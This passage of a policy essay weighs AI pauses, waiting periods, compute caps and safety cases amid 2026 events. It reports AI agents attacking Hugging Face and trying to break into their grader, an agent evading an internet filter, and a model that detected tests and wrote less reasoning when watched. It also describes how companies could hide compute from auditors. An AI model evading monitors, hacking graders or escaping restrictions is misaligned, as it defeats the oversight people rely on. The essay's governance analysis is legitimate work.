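| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and some AI research | Solving the safety problems, potentially after decades |
| Casar–Sanders bill: pause | Training the most advanced models | A new federal department with staff and rules |
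| Casar–Sanders bill: ban | Superintelligence and systems that could lead to it | Only a new law |

The 2025 statement calls for a conditional ban. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Its demand for public support partly answers the objection that experts alone should not decide, but the statement doesn't specify how to measure that support.

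*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as much computing. Existing models would remain in use, so people would keep most of the benefits they already get from AI.

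The bill is the only one of these proposals before a legislature. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

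The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. After the November elections, Casar and other Democrats called for prioritizing such limits in the new Congress. President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him saying of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

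### The argument for a long halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most uncompromising case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, give roughly the following reasoning.

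1. Nobody can read an AI model's goals in its weights, or adjust the weights to give it different ones.
2. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.
3. Much harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.
4. Once AI automates AI research, such systems might follow within months or a few years.
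5. People should therefore not build them until they know how to control them.

The third step matters most. If the worst problems appear only in the most capable systems, then releasing models in steps, as OpenAI does, gives people no practice in dealing with them. If weaker models show milder forms of the same problems, developers can learn from them and carry on. There is some evidence for the second possibility, since today's models already deceive and scheme in ways that researchers can study. But a method that stops a weak model from deceiving its testers may only make a stronger one better at it, and nobody can yet rule that out.

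Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks of AI very small, and says that Anthropic would stop development if it came to believe otherwise. He rejects the idea that developing AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Supporters of a halt also think people can reduce the risk, but they expect it to take much longer.

Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that no government would tolerate such a risk from a nuclear plant. Their argument doesn't settle how long to wait, as the earlier worked example shows for the case where safety work halves the risk only every ten years.

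| Risk today | Best delay if a year costs 0.75% (world death rate) | Best delay if a year costs 0.1% (future people count) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.3 years | 28 years |
| 95% | 33 years | 61 years |

A halt of several decades is therefore reasonable for anyone who thinks disaster is nearly certain or who gives weight to future generations. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent and cares only about people now alive has little reason to support a halt on that basis. They might still want one for other reasons that Scher and colleagues also mention, such as preventing mass unemployment or cyberattacks.

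The AI Futures Project would start with a pause and decide its length later. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown, and might seek a deal such as the draft treaty. American companies would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

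This plan gives the pause a purpose that doesn't depend on scientific progress. But the United States would give up part of its lead before knowing whether China would agree to anything. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### What would people do with the time?

Amodei objected to the 2023 letter on the grounds that nobody could make good use of the time. The letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors would check. Berg's group had used its moratorium in much the same way. But it knew which experiments it was worried about and what an accident would look like, whereas in 2023 the models could not yet do what people feared.

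They can now, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Amodei worries that a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He accepts that his old objection no longer applies. That change supports a pause as well as the slower pace he prefers.

Lifland thinks a year or two would be far too short for researchers to work out with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how long this will take, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

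Safety researchers also need models to work on. Under the draft treaty, scientists could go on studying existing models and training small ones. The Casar–Sanders bill is much stricter. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Researchers often test a safety method by fine-tuning a model (training it a little further), so without an exemption the pause would block much of the research it is meant to make time for.

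### Would progress jump when a halt ended?

Critics of a pause often warn of an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or ideas that makes progress jump when the pause ends. Suppose governments forbid larger training runs for two years, but companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse used growth rates of 4.5-fold a year for computing power and threefold for algorithms. At those rates, a company could use 20 times as much computing power when the halt ends, and use it nine times as efficiently. That is equivalent to a 180-fold increase in computing power in one step, with no intermediate models to learn from.

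The jump would still leave AI no more advanced than it would have been without a halt, and society would have had two more years to prepare. The jump would probably be smaller than 180-fold, because companies have less reason to buy chips they may not use. Governments could shrink it further by raising the limit in stages. If they let training runs grow at the old yearly rate after the halt, progress would follow the old path two years late.

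This is good advice for anyone designing a halt, and the 2023 letter didn't follow it. But staged limits don't stop other companies from catching up while the leaders are paused, so more companies may be racing when the halt ends.

Better algorithms also weaken a halt while it is in force. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations achieves after about two years what took 10²⁵ at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict both computing power and research into better algorithms, and keep track of new chips. Restricting research and tracking chips would reduce the overhang but require much more intrusive enforcement.

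### The powers a halt would need

Unlike Berg's moratorium, the draft treaty would need enforcement. Intelligence agencies would search for AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are leading AI chips, outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would interview researchers to find out whether they were doing forbidden work. The coalition could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join, and disrupt their projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would create some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present race creates more.

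The limits on chips are easier to defend than the limits on research. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect hobbyists or most small businesses. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a halt on stronger models would not take away the chatbots people already use.

A research ban has to cover ideas, which are easy to copy and hard to define. The United States tried something similar in the 1990s, when it restricted the export of encryption software. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the software's source code was protected speech, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would probably face the same challenge in court.

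Vague definitions add to the danger. The Casar–Sanders bill would also ban developing, possessing or funding any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists examples such as deceiving humans, helping to design biological weapons, and being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' press release attributes some of these traits to today's models. People who broke the rules recklessly, without intending to, could face prison.

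If Reason is right, the bill would permanently ban many existing models, though it is presented as only a pause on developing new ones. Casar probably did not intend this, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. He has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. That bill would still need to define the term carefully, because companies have used AI for years to write code that filters their data, which is a mild form of recursive self-improvement, as Amodei points out in a passage Lifland quotes.

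### Halts that outlast their purpose

Opponents of moratoria also fear that a temporary halt will become permanent. The record is mixed. Biologists lifted most of the recombinant DNA moratorium after seven months. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop work on more transmissible bird flu viruses for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The proposed five-year moratorium on heritable genome editing would have ended in 2024, and in 2025 scientists asked for ten more years.

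The difference seems to be who wanted each halt to end and what had to happen first. Hundreds of biologists were impatient to use recombinant DNA, and a committee could decide whether a laboratory was secure. Few people need heritable editing, because parents can usually avoid passing on a disease by testing embryos, and nobody has the authority to declare that society has reached a consensus about it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence also sets conditions that nobody has the authority to declare met, so a ban on its terms could last a very long time. But AI companies have far more money at stake than biologists did in 1975, and would press hard to have it lifted early.

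Some supporters want a halt that is hard to end. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt on building new AI data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, it would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended it. Lander also wanted a halt to continue by default for the germline, so that the people who wished to proceed would have to make their case.

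This can be sensible when the halt is narrow. The Nation reports that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment twice raised the option of suspending genetic testing in workplaces, as a substitute for strong laws against discrimination, but Congress never suspended it. A suspension would have given employers who wanted the tests a reason to support a law, and it would have protected workers in the meantime. With a halt on all advanced AI, people would also forgo many benefits while Congress debated.

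The Casar–Sanders pause would end when the new department had its staff and its rules, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but opposition in the Senate left it without a confirmed director until July 2013. Senators who wanted to stop advanced AI for good could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's secretary. A president who wanted to end the pause quickly could appoint people who would write weak rules.

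## How could AI be paced, and how much time would it buy?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A strict limit on the computing power companies use for that research might delay it by about a year. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". Both estimates come from very uncertain modelling, but they suggest that gentler methods, such as the waiting period, would gain much less time than he wants.

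### From the employees' letter to a proposed law

In late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not call for a slowdown.

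More than 1,300 employees signed the letter, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Fist and Khan find three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be very risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They think the evidence supports rapid progress towards automation, but that nobody knows how much automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They still favour preparing, because a country can't use tools for slowing down in an emergency unless it has already built them.

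Some signatories wanted more. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said companies must coordinate to slow down. Altman, who usually favours moving fast, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could harden itself against new capabilities.

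In September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their task, and had tried to break into the program that graded them. He thought every frontier company should act as if its own agents had done this.

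He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, then agree with other companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support.

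Amodei wanted to use the time mainly for alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. Researchers would study the faults of current models, companies would build better safeguards, and outside evaluators would check the results.

On November 30 he turned to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

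1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the authorities can block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
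4. A much more capable model may not help to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, or longer if the responsible agency decides so.
5. The authorities can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety and security.

Only the waiting period would automatically slow every frontier company. The power to block a model would slow a company only if somebody found a problem, and assessments and evaluators would mostly supply information. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

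### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a company that finishes training a new model may study it and use it for safety and security work, but must keep using the older model for research that makes future models more capable. This gives people some time to find the new model's faults before it helps develop its successor. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.

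Short waits can add up, because delaying one model also delays the next. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a new model takes eight months to build without help from AI, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it.

| New model | Finished with no wait | With a half-month wait | With a two-month wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Month 8 | Month 8 | Month 8 |
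| Second | Month 12 | Month 12.25 | Month 13 |
| Third | Month 14 | Month 14.5 | Month 16 |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 15.75 | Month 18 |
| Fifth | Month 15.5 | Month 16.5 | Month 19 |

The delay is small at first and grows as the waits add up. By the fifth model, two-month waits have caused a delay of three and a half months.

The AI Futures Project's estimates follow the same pattern. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks if it applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

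These figures are generous because they assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make a series of modest upgrades without triggering a wait.

There are other ways around it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could run the new model on computers that auditors don't know about. It could also have an outside customer do AI research with the new model and bring back the results, or use a rival's newest model for its own research. The exemption for safety work is another loophole, because an experiment that makes training more reliable can serve both safety and capabilities.

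Anthropic currently decides which work is exempt. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that this makes the rule a request from the company to its own staff. A law would give the decision to an agency, which would need to see the company's internal records to enforce the rule.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested a much longer wait, with companies using only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A "freeze" is stricter because it bars every model above a fixed capability level from AI research, however old.

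### Compute caps

A compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how such a cap could work.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, with which model and data, and for how long.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100.
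3. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else.
4. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.
5. The company moves computing power to other uses until capabilities research is below the cap.

In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the company's computing power, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Users would get more of the AI that already exists, which makes it easier to win support for a cap than for a halt. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour a similar shift for this reason, but only once automated research crosses a danger threshold.

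Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

A cap on the percentage of computing power that a company spends on capabilities weakens as the company buys more chips. Suppose the company would otherwise spend 66 percent on capabilities, counting the customer conversations it trains on. A 15 percent cap cuts that by a factor of 4.4. But if total computing power grows by 180 percent a year, the rate used in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) and in the AI Futures Project's model, the capped research will regain its pre-cap computing power in about 17 months. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests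 a limit that would not grow with the company's computing power, such as 10 percent of what the company had at the end of 2026.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also gives a reason to limit the growth of computing power. In its simple model, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. If that length now doubles every four months, it would then double every eight. But the model excludes the possibility that AI keeps accelerating through better software alone, which is much of what supporters of pacing fear.

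A company could cheat by hiding some of its chips or labeling capabilities research as safety research. Larsen and Dean therefore count any job that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, though this restricts some useful safety research. They concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. According to the fuller version on their website, auditors could use extra measures to keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company under a 15 percent cap could be spending 21 percent undetected.

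Lifland and colleagues had suggested another solution in August. A company would use, for example, at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. It would also publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. An auditor would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety, since few companies would publish a valuable capabilities advance for their rivals to copy. If researchers made such an advance by accident, though, the rule would help spread it.

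### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Under capability thresholds, a company may keep developing a model until it reaches a level of ability that regulators consider dangerous. The company must then present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for its intended use. If the case doesn't convince independent reviewers, the company cannot train the model further or deploy it until it has fixed the problem.

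This rule slows only the models that seem dangerous, and it rewards companies for making them safer. A company might accept a less efficient method of building AI if reviewers could understand the result better. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a well-run system of this kind would be ideal, though harder to carry out than the alternatives. In one example they gave, a company must keep the existential risk it poses below 1 percent a month. Such a company could still run a total risk of about 11 percent over a year, so much depends on the number the regulator picks.

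A larger difficulty is that the test evidence may be worthless. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under a strict threshold rule, an inconclusive result would have to count as a failure, but a company would have a strong incentive to argue that it should count as a pass or to look for a more lenient reviewer.

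Regulators also need a good measure of capability. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed basing pacing on perplexity, which measures how well a newly pretrained model predicts text. Perplexity is hard to dispute, but it would miss the large improvements companies make after pretraining. The AI writer Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*.

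Nobody can say how long thresholds would delay AI development. The delay could be zero or many years, depending on how often reviewers refuse approval and how long the repairs take.

### Should a slowdown wait for proof of danger?

Amodei prefers thresholds, and the AI Futures Project prefers compute caps. Westover gives the group's case against relying on safety cases at present.

- Waiting for a dangerous model is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects.
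- A company can be dangerous without deploying anything, because spies could steal its methods and use them carelessly.
- Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe, so reviewers will rely on loose judgments. Under heavy commercial pressure they will tend to approve, and companies will carry on with "a stamp of approval".
- A promise to stop later is hard for others to believe, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious.

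He also worries that a confused review process might hold a safe model back for too long, delaying benefits and giving an adversary time to get ahead.

His argument about timing is strong. If governments need a year to build an inspection system or negotiate a treaty, a pause that begins when a model fails its review starts a year too late. He is also right that weak evidence makes safety cases easy to abuse. But his preferred cap has a similar problem, since regulators have no scientific basis for choosing between 15 percent and 5. It also slows a careful company as much as a careless one. Its main advantage is that an auditor can measure chip hours far more easily than safety.

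Some people who want a slowdown disagree with him. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, would rather block companies from using new models internally than limit their research computing. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that caps are about as good as waiting periods on internal use, or slightly better, though it says this view could well change. A cap slows research immediately, whether humans or AI are doing it, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does most of the research. The post therefore recommends using both if politically feasible, and otherwise whichever is easier to pass.

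A regulator could also combine caps and thresholds by imposing a cap now and loosening it for companies whose safety cases hold up. Similarly, the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model raises its limit as evidence comes in. With such a cap, a company would have to produce evidence to speed up, and confusion about an AI model would delay its release.

### Delayed training runs and embedded evaluators

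Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" for an industry in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland estimates that delaying Anthropic's run will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Anthropic's smaller research projects have continued, so by January its researchers will have better methods to use in the run. The AI Futures Project calls this a "software overhang". It would cancel most of the delay here, and critics see the same problem in a general halt. A rival could also steal the methods while they are unused.

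The six weeks would still help Anthropic if it needs that time to secure the computers that will hold the new model, but they would do almost nothing for the rest of society.

The delay is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The blog concedes that Anthropic probably did move something, because the company had told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. To enforce such a delay on every company, a regulator would have to check that none of them was doing the forbidden training in any of its data centres.

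Embedded evaluators could check whether an AI company keeps to its promised waiting period or cap. They would work inside the company, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They would see its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents and broken promises. Evaluators would not slow development by themselves, but without them the public has to take the company's word that it is keeping its promises.

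The New Indian Express illustrates the need for verification with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. AI training is also hard to detect from a distance, because a data centre that is training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions.

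Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit evaluators, but Mowshowitz thinks the promise "has not entirely survived contact with reality". They let evaluators in but withhold material to protect their intellectual property, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. METR is one of very few organisations that both the companies and their critics trust, and it couldn't provide evaluators for every company by itself.

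### How far can anyone trust the estimates?

| Method | Estimated delay | What it delays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| | About 4 weeks | Automation of most white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
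| | About 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of most white-collar work |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | About a year | Intelligence explosion |

The estimates for waiting periods and the training delay come from a computer model that AI Futures Project rebuilt in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and has adjusted since. The model first projects when AI will be able to do all the coding in an AI company, based on the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. It then estimates how good AI becomes at "research taste", the judgment needed to choose worthwhile experiments. Better taste speeds up research, which produces AI with still better taste. To estimate the effect of a rule, the forecasters compare the projected dates with and without it. They run the model under many different assumptions and report the median delay.

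Small changes in the assumptions can move the dates by years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points to one number that determines whether each doubling in task length comes more easily than the last. Changing that number moves the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. According to the note, task length is probably too poorly defined for anyone to determine the number.

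Ronbodkin's version of the model separates two kinds of taste. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at large scale, which AI can practise because the results are easy to check. The second is knowing whether a better test score reflects anything of real value, which takes longer to find out. In the model, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 if AI improves slowly at the second kind, and in June 2027 if it improves equally fast at both. The 20-month gap is longer than any delay in the table.

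Uncertainty about the arrival date only partly carries over to the delay, because the same error affects the dates with and without the rule. But the delay also depends on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. If AI helped researchers only modestly, a waiting period would do little, though society would then have more time anyway.

The forecasters also have a stake in the results. They think the milder measures are too weak, and Larsen and Dean estimated the delay their own proposal would cause. The forecasters publish their assumptions, but nobody seems to have tested the estimates against an actual slowdown.

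Even if the figures are roughly right, two months is less time than most preparation takes. It might be enough to fix a serious security hole or run another round of tests. But even California's SB 53 took a year from proposal to taking effect, and only the compute cap would provide that much time.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did stop parts of their work several times in 2026.

| Period | Company | What it stopped or held back | Reason |
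| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until August 28 | Tighter security and more safety tests |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Better alignment and security |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around its internet restrictions |
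| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of some new ones | Protecting the model's weights, alignment and detecting misuse |

OpenAI gives the August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's pause doesn't seem to have solved the problem. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got past a filter during a training run on September 20 and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work on its strongest models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites during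 the summer.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The pause had at least partly ended by late November. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and it could hardly have tested and released a new flagship under the full pause, which covered evaluation and tool use as well as training. It is unclear exactly when OpenAI resumed training, or what convinced it that this was safe.

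OpenAI also did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this to the model's failure to stay within its authorised scope. In this case a test did stop a release, but OpenAI itself ran the test, judged the result and decided what to do next.

Anthropic has given the most detailed account of how it is using its time. It moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that make models more capable, to safety and similar work, and more than 100 others are following. Sensitive models must now run on computing clusters with strict limits on access, and the company is reviewing its training data and environments for anything that encourages bad behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.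 Much of this is security work, where progress is fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to know in advance whether Anthropic's next model will be better aligned.

Nothing obliged Anthropic to delay. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic kept releasing products in the autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on November 9. It has promised to extend the delay past January if its safety work is unfinished, but it will decide for itself whether that work is finished.

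Companies have stopped quickly after alarming incidents. Their pauses have lasted weeks rather than months, and the company that paused has always decided when to start again.

### Who should set the pace?

Companies' commitments might last longer if they agreed on them together. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver in September. By November he was arguing that only a law could make all companies comply.

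Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks such a law would be dangerous, and called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. He objects, Freedom Bunker reports, that Amodei writes pages about how to align AI but nothing about how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also argues that established companies, which can afford many lawyers, would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

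The second complaint is an old one. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Anthropic had also listed its shares on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's second essay. But his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would restrict Anthropic first and leave most start-ups alone. They would hurt a newcomer mainly when it was about to catch up, and a delay that reduced an established company's lead could leave the newcomer without funding.

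Le Pogam's worry that officials could abuse the power to block training, crippling a company the government disliked or favouring one it liked, is harder to answer. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is immature, but he would still rather have the government make them than the companies. A fixed waiting period gives officials much less discretion than reviewing a safety case does, but Amodei would weaken that advantage by letting the agency lengthen the wait substantially.

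Fist and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments may regulate badly. They would start with measures that are useful in any case, such as more public information about automated research and better ways to verify agreements. They also reject any system that puts cautious companies at a disadvantage.

Mowshowitz has the opposite fear, that the rules would be too weak. He supports requiring risk reports and outside tests, but he doesn't see how a law could stop a company from gaming them. Anthropic already has one safety framework that it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. He also finds no argument in Amodei's essay that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it, because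 the answer would show whether Amodei objects to pausing at all or only to pausing alone.

Most Americans seem to want a slower pace. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polls in which 67 percent say AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. But a legislator can't tell from these answers how much slowing people want, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with a 90-day wait or might want the whole project stopped.

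President Trump opposes pacing and can veto a bill. The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes, so they would need many Republicans to join them. Wiblin thinks Congress could still make progress by adding AI rules to bills it has to pass, or by starting with measures both parties like. For example, he suggests forbidding companies to train more powerful models until they can protect their existing ones from Chinese theft. A legislator could support that as a security measure without endorsing a slowdown, although companies with poor security would have to stop training until they had improved it.

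## Can one company or country slow down if its rivals do not?

A company or country that is ahead can slow down on its own for about as long as its lead lasts. Leads in AI are short, so a longer slowdown requires rivals to join. Whether they would join depends on how dangerous they think the race is and whether each side can tell what the other is doing.

### The race as a game

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

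| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The original table gives 0 to a country that falls behind. This version gives that country 1, so that 0 can stand for a catastrophe that ruins both countries, whoever caused it. It also assumes there is no risk of catastrophe if both hold back. The results below show each payoff multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, for some invented risks.

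| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Payoffs if the rival holds back | Payoffs if the rival races | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10% | Hold back 3, race 3.8 | Hold back 0.95, race 1.8 | Race |
| 30% | 50% | Hold back 3, race 2.8 | Hold back 0.7, race 1 | Do what the rival does |
| 40% | 80% | Hold back 3, race 2.4 | Hold back 0.6, race 0.4 | Hold back |

At the middle level of risk, two countries will both hold back if they trust each other and both race if they don't. At the highest level, a country should hold back even if its rival is racing, because a second racer doubles the danger. But governments act on their own estimates of the risk. If one believes the risk is 5 percent, it will race, and a rival that believes it is 30 percent will then race too.

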